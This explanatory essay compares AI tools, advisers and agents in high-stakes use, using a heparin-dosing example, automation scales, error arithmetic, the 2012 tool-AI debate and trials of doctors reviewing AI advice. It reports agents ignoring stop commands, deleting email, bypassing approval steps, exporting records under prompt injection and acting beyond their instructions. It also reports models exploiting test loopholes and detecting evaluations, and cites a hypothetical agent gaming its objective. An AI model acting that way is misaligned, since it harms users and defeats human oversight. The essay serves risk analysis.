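# AI as tool, adviser and agent: how moving from advice to action changes the risks in high-stakes use

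## What tools, advisers and agents are, and how their risks differ

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can take one of three roles in a decision. As a tool, it computes or displays what a person asks for and leaves that person to decide and act. As an adviser, it recommends a judgement or an action, which a person accepts or rejects. As an agent, it pursues an objective by choosing and carrying out a series of actions itself. The role matters most in high-stakes use, where an error can cause death, serious injury, large financial loss, loss of rights or a security crisis.

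At the start of 2025, people still used general-purpose AI mainly as a tool, though developers were working hard on agents, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Companies had since deployed many more agents, mostly to write software or operate a computer on someone's behalf, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Researchers have argued since at least 2012 over whether advanced AI should remain a tool. The terms are still used loosely, and the EU's AI Act does not define "agent", as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes. Engineers also use "tools" to mean the software functions that an agent can call, such as "send payment", though "connectors" is a clearer word for these.

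### One dosing system in three roles

Suppose a hospital wants software to help dose heparin, a drug that slows blood clotting. Too little can leave a patient with a clot in the lung, and too much can cause a fatal bleed.

In the tool version, a nurse types in a weight of 80 kilograms and a rate of 18 units per kilogram per hour, the screen shows 1,440 units per hour, and the nurse decides what to do next. In the adviser version, the software reads the patient's chart and latest clotting test and proposes raising the rate to 1,600 units per hour, which a doctor accepts or rejects. In the agent version, the hospital tells the software to keep the patient's clotting time within a target range and gives it an account that can order blood tests and change the infusion pump's setting. The software then works through the night, ordering a test, reading the result, adjusting the pump and repeating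 the cycle.

All three versions could use the same language model (an AI model trained to predict text, which underlies chatbots and most agents today). The hospital sets the model's role by deciding what to connect it to and which steps need a person's approval.

For *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 695 incidents from two public repositories of AI failures. They sorted the incidents by how much the system did between points of human involvement. A person took part in each of the system's contributions in 453 incidents, and the system took the lead in the other 242. All 12 kinds of failure they identified appeared in both groups, but the failures took different forms as autonomy increased, differing in how far the damage reached and in what anyone could still see, stop or undo. The study compares different incidents, known mostly from press reports,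 so it is weaker evidence than an experiment that tests one model in two set-ups.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, take a similar view from the designer's side, arguing that developers can choose a system's autonomy while holding its abilities fixed. They define autonomy as how far a system runs without its user's involvement, and agency as its capacity to form and carry out an intention, which depends on the connectors it has. A program that can call only a calculator but runs all day in the background has more autonomy and less agency than one that can browse the web, edit files and run code but keeps stopping to ask. The hospital has to choose both what its software can reach and how often it must stop to ask.

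### Scales of automation, from undersea arms to software

Engineers drew such distinctions long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Their report is the origin of a ten-level scale for dividing work between a person and a computer, which later authors usually print in a condensed form:

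- At level 1 the person does everything.
- At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion.
- At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
- At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto and then goes ahead.
- At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and informs the person afterwards: always, only when asked, or only if it decides to.
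- At level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 is easy to overlook but probably the most important one on the scale. If the operator is distracted, the system does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead with the action at level 6.

Operators could take back control fairly easily in the systems of that period. One mechanical arm in development at Sheridan's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could run a stored routine that took a nut off a bolt and put it in a box. The operator could interrupt the routine by pressing a stop button or pulling on the control stick.

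A single ladder of automation levels doesn't show that a designer can automate one part of a job heavily and another not at all. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the work into four functions, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. The heparin calculator automates a little of the analysis. The adviser version automates the first two functions and most of the third, but none of the fourth, while the agent version automates all four.

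Feng and colleagues' scheme for language-model agents defines five roles by what is left for the user to do. The last column of the table applies them to the heparin system.

| User's role | How the user takes part | Heparin system |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and directs the work; the system helps on request and waits for approval of anything it suggests | Nurse asks for a rate, then sets the pump |
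| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over the system's part at any time | Doctor handles the difficult patients and can take back any other |
| Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences when the system asks, often with no means of taking over directly | System plans the night's dosing and asks how cautious to be about bleeding |
| Approver | Steps in only to clear obstacles, supply passwords or sign off consequential actions | System runs the infusion and asks before any large change |
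| Observer | Reads the log and holds an emergency off-switch | System runs the infusion; staff can only shut it down |

Feng and colleagues call the system an agent in every row, but in the operator's row it works as a tool or an adviser, because the person plans the work and nothing takes effect without them. Feng and colleagues recommend that arrangement for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and the approver's arrangement for work with many small decisions where a mistake does little harm.

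The approver's row depends on approval steps, where the system must wait for a person to agree before it carries out an action. Feng and colleagues warn that people who approve actions all day may stop reading what they approve, and that the system has to identify which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval and can get this wrong.

### How a language model becomes an agent

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot touch a pump. The part that can is a layer of ordinary software around the model, which engineers call the harness. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the harness as the software that supplies the control loop and executes the connectors, and gives the loop three steps: gather context, take action, observe the outcome. With the objective and the plan written out, a night on the heparin ward would go like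 this:

1. Someone states the objective: keep the clotting time of the patient in bed 12 within the target range.
2. The model produces a plan in text, beginning with a fresh blood test.
3. The model writes a connector call, a short structured request such as "order clotting test, bed 12". The harness recognises the request and runs it.
4. The laboratory's result comes back, and the harness adds it to the text in front of the model.
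5. The model produces the next step from everything now in that text, perhaps a request to lower the pump rate, and the loop returns to step 3 until the model reports that it has finished or the harness stops it.

What the agent can do at step 3 depends on its connectors and its permissions, which determine what its account is technically able to read, change or delete. An approval step also belongs at step 3, between the model's request and its execution. If the hospital requires a doctor to approve every request that involves the pump, the system becomes an adviser on dosage again, with the same model and the same objective. Removing that requirement, which might take one line in a settings file, turns it back into an agent.

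### What changes when the system acts

An AI system's text can do harm even when the system isn't connected to any outside tools. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI agents, points to a series of wrongful-death suits over ChatGPT, a chatbot. It argues that agents transform the risk by turning output into action.

The most general risk is that steps run in sequence with nobody checking in between. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes how an invented fact can lead to a wrong connector call and then influence later steps. If a referral letter gives our patient's weight as 176 pounds and the model records 176 kilograms, the calculated rate comes to 3,168 units per hour, more than double the right one. A nurse standing next to an 80-kilogram patient has a fair chance of noticing. In the agent version, the wrong weight stays in the text and every later calculation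 uses it. Wang and colleagues describe a similar case in which the coding agent of the company Lovable wrote a login check with the logic reversed, so that it blocked legitimate users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) warns that operations which look safe individually can combine into something harmful. For example, an agent might order two modest increases in heparin, the second before the effect of the first has shown up in a blood test.

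An agent can also act too fast for anyone to respond to a warning. Wang and colleagues found 60 incidents in which people could see the failure but had no real opportunity to stop it, and 54 of those involved high autonomy. They draw no conclusions from the size of such differences, because their counts reflect what the press and the repositories picked up. Even a slower agent can be hard to stop. A director of alignment at Meta watched an agent start deleting her email, and it kept going despite the stop commands she sent from her phone. She had nothing like the mechanical arm's control stick, so she had to get to her computer and end the program there. By then it had deleted more than 200 messages.

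Attackers can also exploit an agent's permissions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or a database, and the agent acts on them. The attacker needs no password because the agent already has one. An attack on the adviser version of the heparin system could produce a bad recommendation, which a doctor might still refuse, but the same attack on the agent version could affect the pump directly. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, a request phrased as routine administration induced a financial firm's account-reconciliation agent to export 45,000 customer records. The export required no approval and was logged only after the data had left.

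Even without an attacker, a system can cause problems by meeting its objective in a way nobody intended. A journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs near his home, and it bought a dozen on his card for about $31. An agent managing heparin could appear to meet the objective "keep the clotting time within range" by testing less often when a bad result is likely. That example is hypothetical, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models have become better at exploiting loopholes in developers' tests.

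Reversibility also changes, meaning whether someone can undo an action, how fast, and with what effort or loss. Anyone can correct a wrong number on a screen. Once the heparin is in the patient, staff can stop the pump and give an antidote, but neither will undo a bleed in the brain. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed another member from a waiting list while testing what it could do in a booking system. When asked to put the person back, it reported that it could not. They conclude that reversibility depends on which actions the agent has permission to take and what those actions leave intact, so designers cannot add it afterwards with an undo button.

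Finally, responsibility becomes harder to assign. A nurse who misuses a calculator and a doctor who accepts a bad recommendation are both identifiable, even if blaming them is not always fair. When the agent sets the pump wrongly, those who might be responsible include the doctor who wrote the objective, the hospital department that set the permissions, the supplier of the harness and the developer of the model. The person who lost a place on the waiting list had no connection with the agent or its user. Wang and colleagues assign part of the responsibility to whoever configured the deployment, which seems right but leaves open how large that part is.

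Approval steps failed in several ways in the incidents that Wang and colleagues studied, although requiring approval seems the natural safeguard against most of these risks. An agent can bypass the step, or the designers may have left it out for the one operation that mattered. The person responsible for approval may also have stopped checking. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it, and a machine's good record makes this bias worse. One Tesla driver had used the Autopilot driving system regularly for months. On his last trip, it was on for 37 of 41 minutes. His hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of those 37 minutes, despite seven visual and six audible warnings, and the car drove under a lorry that was crossing the road.

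### The arithmetic of uncaught errors

A little algebra shows how much depends on the person who checks. Let *e* be the chance that any one step contains an error, and let *c* be the catch rate, the share of the system's errors that a person notices and stops before they take effect. An error then gets through a given step with probability *e*(1 − *c*), and the step passes without an uncaught error with probability 1 − *e*(1 − *c*). If the steps are independent, the chance that all *n* of them pass is that number raised to the power *n*. So the chance of at least one uncaught error is

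1 − (1 − *e*(1 − *c*))ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per step, the results are as follows.

| Catch rate | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps | Steps until an uncaught error is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 347 |
| 20% | 0.8% | 8% | 55% | 87 |
| 0% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 69 |

The bottom row is an agent that nobody watches. The other two could be an adviser with a careful reader and an adviser with a careless one, whose risk is much closer to the agent's. A doctor who stops one error in five reduces the risk over 100 recommendations only from 63% to 55%. An adviser is safer than an agent only to the extent that its reader catches errors. The share of errors the reader catches has to be measured, as controlled trials have done with doctors who receive AI advice.

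A lower error rate can make up for missing checks, but it has to be much lower. To keep the risk over 100 steps to 5% without checks, the system can make an error in only about one step in 2,000. If checks catch 80% of errors, it can make an error in one step in 390.

The formula's weakest assumption is that errors are independent, because real errors cluster. In the extreme case, an agent gets either every step of a job right or every step wrong. An error rate of 1% then means that 1% of jobs go wrong, rather than the formula's 63%, but each of those jobs contains 100 errors. The mistaken weight is an example of clustering. Errors can also cluster across systems, since agents built on the same model may fail in the same way at the same time, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence for this in deployed systems as limited.

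Agents can also correct themselves, because the loop feeds results back to the model. After the overdose caused by the wrong weight, the next clotting test would come back far too high, and a competent agent would cut the rate. In the formula this works like a higher *c*, except that the agent catches the error after the drug has gone in. That may be good enough for actions that are easy to reverse.

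An agent's risk also depends on whether its errors are predictable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent that always fails at the same tasks can have the same average success rate as one that fails at random. A hospital could require approval for just the tasks that the first agent fails at, but it would have to check everything the second one does. The researchers tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. The paper dates from February 2026, so newer models may do better.

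The formula's largest omission is severity. It counts a rate rounded from 1,440 to 1,450 units as one error, the same as a tenfold overdose. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* rates failures by how widely the harm could spread, whether it is reversible, how autonomous the agent was at the time and whether anyone could have detected the problem beforehand, though the ratings are the paper's own judgements. Rabanser and colleagues multiply the chance that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity when it does, with a weight of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 10% of its tasks therefore scores the same as one that commits a high-severity violation in 2.5% of them, though few hospitals would consider the two equally acceptable. For this reason, they also report frequency and severity separately, and they keep safety out of their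 overall reliability score, where good average behaviour could hide a rare catastrophe. Aviation regulators set a separate target for catastrophic failures of one in a billion flight hours.

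## The 2012 proposal to build advanced AI as a tool, and the replies

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that developers of very advanced AI build it to report its conclusions and leave all action to people. He was explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at every kind of intellectual work. The institute expected an AGI to pursue some goal too skillfully for anyone to resist, so it wanted to find a goal that would be safe to give it. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) put the chance of catastrophe above 90% even if 100 of the world's ablest experts had checked the goal. He thought a system with no goal to pursue would be much safer.

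Karnofsky had tried the idea out a year earlier on Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) contains a transcript of their call and the six weeks of emails that followed. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. He suspected that the institute's concepts might not apply at all to the AI people eventually built.

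### Calculating without executing

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings, and the program is not rewarded for misleading the driver.

In an email of 18 May 2011 Karnofsky sketched an AGI on the same pattern. His few lines of code work like this:

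1. Turn the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes.
2. Take each possible action in turn and predict its outcome from a fixed set of data.
3. Score that outcome, and keep the action if it beats the best one so far.
4. After the last action, call a function named report(), which breaks the winner into its parts and displays what each would probably lead to.

Karnofsky's 2012 essay describes both tools and agents as working in two steps. Both first calculate which action would most increase some quantity P, given a set of data D. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the action's likely effects and the other actions that scored well, whereas the agent executes the action. Karnofsky argued that programmers can choose either second step wherever the calculation is separate, as it was in nearly all existing software. He also suspected, without much confidence,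 that intelligence always involves comparing possible actions before taking one.

His term "tool" also covers advisers. The heparin calculator and the software that proposes a new rate to the doctor would both count as tools, because neither can control the pump.

Some people expected AGI to come from a program that rewrites its own code, and thought such a program would have to be an agent. Karnofsky replied that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and come out as a better tool. Others pointed out that collecting data is itself a kind of action. He answered that a tool could recommend what data to collect, and that people could stop reviewing particular recommendations once those reviews had proved unnecessary.

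The third objection was that rival teams would build agents to get ahead. Karnofsky thought anyone that reckless would also ignore the institute's safety theory, so the world would need security measures to stop them. His reply is a fair argument against funding the institute, but not against the claim that a race would favour agents.

### How little separates a tool from an agent

Tallinn thought the arrangement was unstable because anyone could connect a trivial "master" program to the tool. The program would query the tool for the best next action, carry it out and repeat. In his example, the program kept querying the tool for data to send over the internet that would reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that adding such a loop would probably be easy. Today's harnesses are loops of this kind with more ordinary objectives.

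Tallinn also asked whether competing groups would try to cut the time their systems spent waiting for a person. Karnofsky said they would, but he did not think it mattered much, because whoever switched on the first such system could use it to overpower the others.

The two largely agreed about the loop and the competitive pressure, but disagreed about how people would behave. Karnofsky expected people to connect software to the world only once they were very confident that it was safe. He wrote that Google Maps does not drive anyone's car, and that connecting it to one was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

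In his last summary, Tallinn broke Karnofsky's position into three claims: the first AGI would be a tool, it would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to make another kind of AGI. He took Karnofsky to be at least 99% confident that all three were true. If the claims are independent, that requires about 99.7% confidence in each. Tallinn's own figure was below 10%, and probably below 1%. Karnofsky said the summary was not exactly his position but might be close enough.

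### Whether people can judge the advice

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, questioned how much protection a report gives. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), he accepted that a tool might turn out to be the best design, but denied that it was an obvious or easy one.

Yudkowsky first addressed the calculation step. No program can try every possible action, and even Google Maps uses shortcuts to search the possible routes. For harder problems, someone has to invent the shortcuts. By his account, it took 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's cube need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. A system that improved on such work would have to do original research, and write and run its own code, before it had anything to report. The step that Karnofsky treated as pure calculation would therefore involve a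 good deal of activity.

Yudkowsky next argued that people cannot check a plan they do not understand. The full explanation of why the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move is a search through billions of move sequences. If an AI proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, the researchers may be unable to confirm that the protein will fold as predicted. This objection is strongest where checking an answer is about as hard as finding it. Anyone can see whether a Rubik's cube is solved, but a doctor checking a proposed heparin rate has to go back to the chart.

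Yudkowsky argued that if the designers require plans that people can understand, the system has to select an explanation by predicting what the user will believe after reading it, so it is optimising the user's beliefs. He borrowed an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that the patient will certainly die soon, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost and makes the prediction come true.

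A different scoring rule would create a different problem. If the system scores explanations by how good the final result is, a useful falsehood can score higher than the truth. If it scores them by how happy the user becomes, it may persuade people to take drugs.

Karnofsky answered in the comments that a fixed routine, with no scoring of its own, could print the plan and answer questions about it. He used AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, as an example. Developers would have an approximation of AIXI compute a plan, inspect the printout, adjust the scoring if the plan looked destructive, and carry out a good plan by other means. After enough good plans, they could automate more of the process. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI adds up the predictions of a vast number of programs, and that nobody knows what the contents of those programs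 represent, so a printing routine would have nothing readable to print.

The argument about beliefs therefore depends on how the software chooses what to display. It hardly applies to Google Maps, which draws every route by the same rules. The argument applies better to chatbots, because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards answers people like whether or not they are true.

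Plans, like explanations, can be seductive. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong (2012) pointed out that a real plan would be a long series of payments, emails and commands, so the user would rely on a summary of it. A plan also fails if people abandon it halfway, so a system that takes this into account will favour plans that nobody wants to stop, at least until it is too late. Armstrong concluded that a superintelligent tool would be only slightly safer than an agent.

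That conclusion assumes that the score includes people's reactions. Suppose the heparin software rates each proposal by the patient's expected clotting time after the doctor has decided. A mediocre change that the doctor is sure to accept could then score higher than a better one that the doctor might question. If the software rates each dose as though the patient had already received it, the doctor's reaction has no effect on the score. Designers can choose the second method, but a company that tunes its product to raise the acceptance rate brings the problem back.

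Yudkowsky admitted that he had not managed to state precisely what a person's approval adds to an AI's suggestion. For ordinary software, a reasonable measure is the share of wrong suggestions that the person catches. But measuring this requires someone who can tell afterwards which suggestions were wrong, and there might be no such person for the plans he had in mind.

### Bostrom's oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

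The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided advanced AI into four types in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace summarised the first three for a reading group in *Superintelligence 15* (2014). An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts in the world on its own, perhaps toward distant objectives. Bostrom defined the fourth type, the tool, as a system "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour" (quoted by a reader in the group's next discussion, *Superintelligence 16*).

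Karnofsky's definition depends on what happens to the output, while Bostrom's depends on how the system works inside. An oracle might be an agent that pursues a goal entirely through its answers, and it would still have that goal without access to the world. Bostrom also doubted that leaving out an explicit goal would be enough, since a sufficiently powerful search for solutions can behave much as if it had one.

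Bostrom thought it was uncertain whether an oracle is safer than a genie, or a genie safer than a sovereign. Each type can more or less do the work of the others. An oracle that works perfectly can still be dangerous if one person decides what to ask it and what to do with the answers.

A genie or a sovereign could also describe what it is about to do, as an agent does at an approval step. Grace doubted that such a preview would help if the system misunderstood what people value and had no sign of its mistake, because it could not identify which details to point out. The same problem arises with simpler mistakes, such as a wrong patient weight. A request to approve 3,168 units of heparin per hour is more useful if it shows the recorded weight of 176 kilograms, but the software has no reason to highlight a figure it treats as correct.

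### Why agents might replace tools anyway

Karnofsky had described nearly all software as a partner that makes suggestions. Yudkowsky replied that most software acts without asking. Computers reallocate their memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without a person's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He argued that people notice the small part of software that communicates with them, and that in the rest, consulting a person usually takes too much time or effort or adds too little. But his examples are narrow systems that engineers can test thoroughly, so they are weaker evidence on whether anyone should let a general-purpose system act without approval.

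In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, Gwern Branwen argued that tools will lose to agents for two reasons. The first is economic. People want to reach their destination without driving, and good directions are only a substitute for that. An agent also avoids the cost and delay of keeping a person in the loop.

The delay puts a limit on speed. Suppose human review takes a share *h* of the time needed for each decision, and everything else becomes *s* times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

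1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

The overall speedup cannot exceed 1/*h*, however large *s* becomes. If review takes half the time, speeding up everything else can at most double the pace. The table starts with software that needs 60 seconds per decision and a reviewer who needs another 60.

| Software's time | Reviewer's time | Speed compared with the start | Further speed-up from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
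| 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 1 × | 2 × |
| 6 seconds | 60 seconds | 1.8 × | 11 × |
| 0.6 seconds | 60 seconds | 1.98 × | 101 × |

The last column shows why the pressure grows. At first, dropping the reviewer doubles the speed. Once the software is 100 times faster, dropping the reviewer makes the process 101 times faster, even though the reviewer works as fast as before. Hiring more reviewers allows more decisions per hour, but each decision still takes a minute to review.

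How much the delay from human approval matters depends on the work. Gwern gives the example of high-frequency trading, where a firm that waits for people loses to one that doesn't, and mentions the trading firm Knight Capital's losses as a consequence of not waiting. Heparin dosing is much slower. If the ward tests a patient's blood every six hours, a doctor who spends one minute approving each change adds less than 0.3% to the cycle. The hospital might still want to save the doctor's time, but it can't argue that the patient needs a faster decision.

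A reviewer can also make things worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer assistance, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square. Suppose software makes 10 errors in 1,000 decisions and a reviewer catches 8 of them. The review is worthwhile only if it spoils fewer than 8 good decisions. If the software improves to 10 errors in 10,000 decisions and the reviewer still catches 8, the limit becomes fewer than 8 spoiled decisions in 10,000. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but a hospital might accept several needless delays to prevent one fatal overdose.

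Second, Gwern argues that agents will also be more intelligent, because a system learns better when it can choose what to compute and what to study. Researchers who examine a clinical trial's results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial would need. Neural networks translate better when they can focus on the relevant parts of a sentence.

But many of the choices Gwern lists happen inside the computation or during training. A language model can concentrate on one line of a patient's chart without access to the pump. The argument is a good reason to give a system control over its own reasoning, but it supports access to the outside world mainly where the system needs to run experiments or gather new data.

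Gwern adds a proof, described in the essay as trivial, that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool. An agent can act as a tool by choosing only to communicate, and it also has options that a tool lacks. It therefore does as well as a tool where action is useless and can do better where action helps.

The proof is sound but limited, because an agent does not always choose its best option. Gwern explicitly assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploration. On a heparin ward, that exploration could include overdoses. The proof also concerns performance and does not show that an agent is safe. The same reasoning about options implies that the worst an agent can do is at least as bad as the worst a tool can do.

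### How the forecasts turned out

Karnofsky lost confidence in his argument within a few years. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalled once thinking that the tool-agent distinction might explain why so few experts worried about AGI. In a longer companion document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that he had not seen any AI researchers use the distinction in response to Bostrom's book.

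He also gave two technical reasons. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks, made it extremely hard to see how a system reached its answers. He still thought the tool approach had some potential.

Language models became broadly useful before they became agents, as Karnofsky's default picture would suggest. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it could discuss almost any subject but do little except write back. West (2023), in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing this, but judged that Gwern's prediction seemed to be proving correct, because people were turning the models into agents as fast as they could. The spread of agents since then supports that judgement.

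Tallinn was right that a simple loop would be enough to turn a tool into an agent. The least accurate prediction was Karnofsky's, that people would wait until they were very confident before letting AI act. People gave agents access to email accounts, payment cards and customer records while the agents were still making serious mistakes with them.

Gwern's economic argument has held up better than the argument about intelligence. The models that became widely capable first learned by predicting text, without acting in the world, although developers have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning. In a later note to the essay, Gwern admits some surprise at how well GPT-3, an early language model, could imitate agents after training on text alone, and suggests that the line between tools and agents is less firm than either side assumed.

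Both sides had also imagined a system that searches through actions for the highest score. One comment under West's post cites the institute's parable of an enchanted broom that is told to fill a cauldron and floods the room, because more water makes it slightly more certain that the cauldron is full. Language models mostly interpret such requests with common sense. This weakens the case for expecting absurdly literal behaviour from today's systems, but it does not settle Yudkowsky's argument about plans too complex for anyone to check.

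Market success does not show that agents are the better choice for high-stakes work, where a hospital or an army can decide that the extra speed is not worth the risk. Several researchers still propose AI that does not act, including a design called Scientist AI. Unlike in 2012, a developer who wants to stop at report() now has to resist commercial pressure to go further.

### Whether "agent" is the right word

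Some scholars object to calling any AI system an agent. *AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025) responds to the historian Yuval Harari, who had said on television that AI is an agent and not a tool. Margaryan, a professor of digitalisation at Copenhagen Business School, argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention, and can regulate and reflect on its own conduct. Margaryan believes current machines do none of this, and concludes that AI remains an advanced tool that people should keep under their control.

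The practical worry is that the word "agent" transfers agency from people to machines, or in fact to the people who design and control the machines. This is a good reason to use it carefully when something goes wrong, since "The agent exported the records" can make it sound as though nobody chose to give the software that permission. Margaryan similarly objects to "collaborator" because collaboration requires both partners to be capable of intention and responsibility.

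The best reply is *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, a talk by the policy researcher Helen Toner (2025). She called the tool view a very reasonable starting point, since it described almost all AI systems at the time, but gave reasons why it might stop being accurate. Developers run an optimisation process over data and test what comes out, rather than assembling a model from parts they understand, as they would a smartphone. Some models have begun to detect when they are being tested, and a test is of little use if the model behaves differently because of it. Companies also have strong incentives to build general systems that carry out long tasks with little review.

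Toner's reasons don't depend on a machine having intentions or feelings. She suggests that a future AI system might resemble a market or a bureaucracy, which is neither a mind nor a tool that a person picks up and puts down. People can reasonably ask what a bureaucracy is optimising for without assuming that it wants anything.

Margaryan and Toner are partly answering different questions. Margaryan's definition helps decide who is responsible, and it seems right on that point, since the hospital cannot blame the heparin software. The functional meaning of "agent" is more useful for deciding what safeguards the ward needs, because it identifies software that can change the pump's rate while the doctor is asleep.

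## Doctors given AI advice: how often people catch its mistakes

The argument for keeping AI as an adviser depends on competent people rejecting bad advice. Some of the best evidence on whether they do comes from medicine, because researchers can give doctors a written case with a known diagnosis, put an error into the AI's recommendation and count how many doctors follow it.

### Trials with planted errors

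*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, carried out in mid-2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases, using their normal reference sources and, if they wished, a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o for each case. Half of the doctors got the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

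| | Sound advice in all six cases | Errors in three of the six | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages probably understate the effect of faulty advice. If they cover all six cases, and the second group did as well as the first wherever its advice was sound, the second group chose the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with faulty advice. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some doctors in the second group may never have seen the errors.

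The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better on their own. It also had no untrained group, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of this research. The course may have reduced the harm, although it did not prevent it.

Experience seems to help somewhat. Sánchez describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. The suggestions were wrong much more often than those of products in clinical use, and no patient depended on the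 answers.

AI can also mislead doctors by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez cites a small study of ten British breast-screening readers who examined the same 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

Individual doctors cannot detect some of an AI system's failures, because seeing one alert at a time doesn't show them how often the system misses cases or raises false alarms. Hundreds of American hospitals used the software company Epic's alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone outside the company had evaluated it. A 2021 study of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

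### A catch rate from real errors

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a system makes by itself. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used a system's own mistakes. Their system, CORA, answers questions about skin disease and cites passages from guidelines and textbooks. Forty-six doctors from 21 countries each went through the same steps for 16 multiple-choice questions:

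1. The doctor answered alone.
2. The doctor saw CORA's answer with its sources, and judged whether each source supported it.
3. The doctor kept or changed the original answer.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and spoiled 23 right ones.

In the published counts, CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The doctor had started with the right answer in 48 of those and kept it in 31. In the other 44, the doctor had also started with a wrong answer and never changed to the right one. Doctors therefore finished with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases, a catch rate of 34%. That is much closer to the 20% assumed for the careless reader in the earlier table of uncaught errors than to the 80% for the careful one.

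Yet the advice was clearly worth having. Suppose only the AI is right in *W* cases and only the doctor is right in *R* cases. Let *a* be the share of the *W* cases in which the doctor adopts the AI's answer, and *k* the share of the *R* cases in which the doctor keeps the right one. The advice then corrects *aW* answers and spoils (1 − *k*)*R*, so it helps on balance if

*R*/*W* < *a*/(1 − *k*)

For someone who accepts all the advice, the right-hand side is 1, and the advice helps only if the AI is right more often than the person. A figure above 1 means the person is filtering the advice. In this study, *R*/*W* was 48/171, or 0.28, far below every limit in the table.

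| Doctor's judgement of the sources | Adopted correct advice (*a*) | Kept a correct answer against wrong advice (*k*) | Limit on *R*/*W* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No source supported the answer | 34% | 92% | 4.3 |
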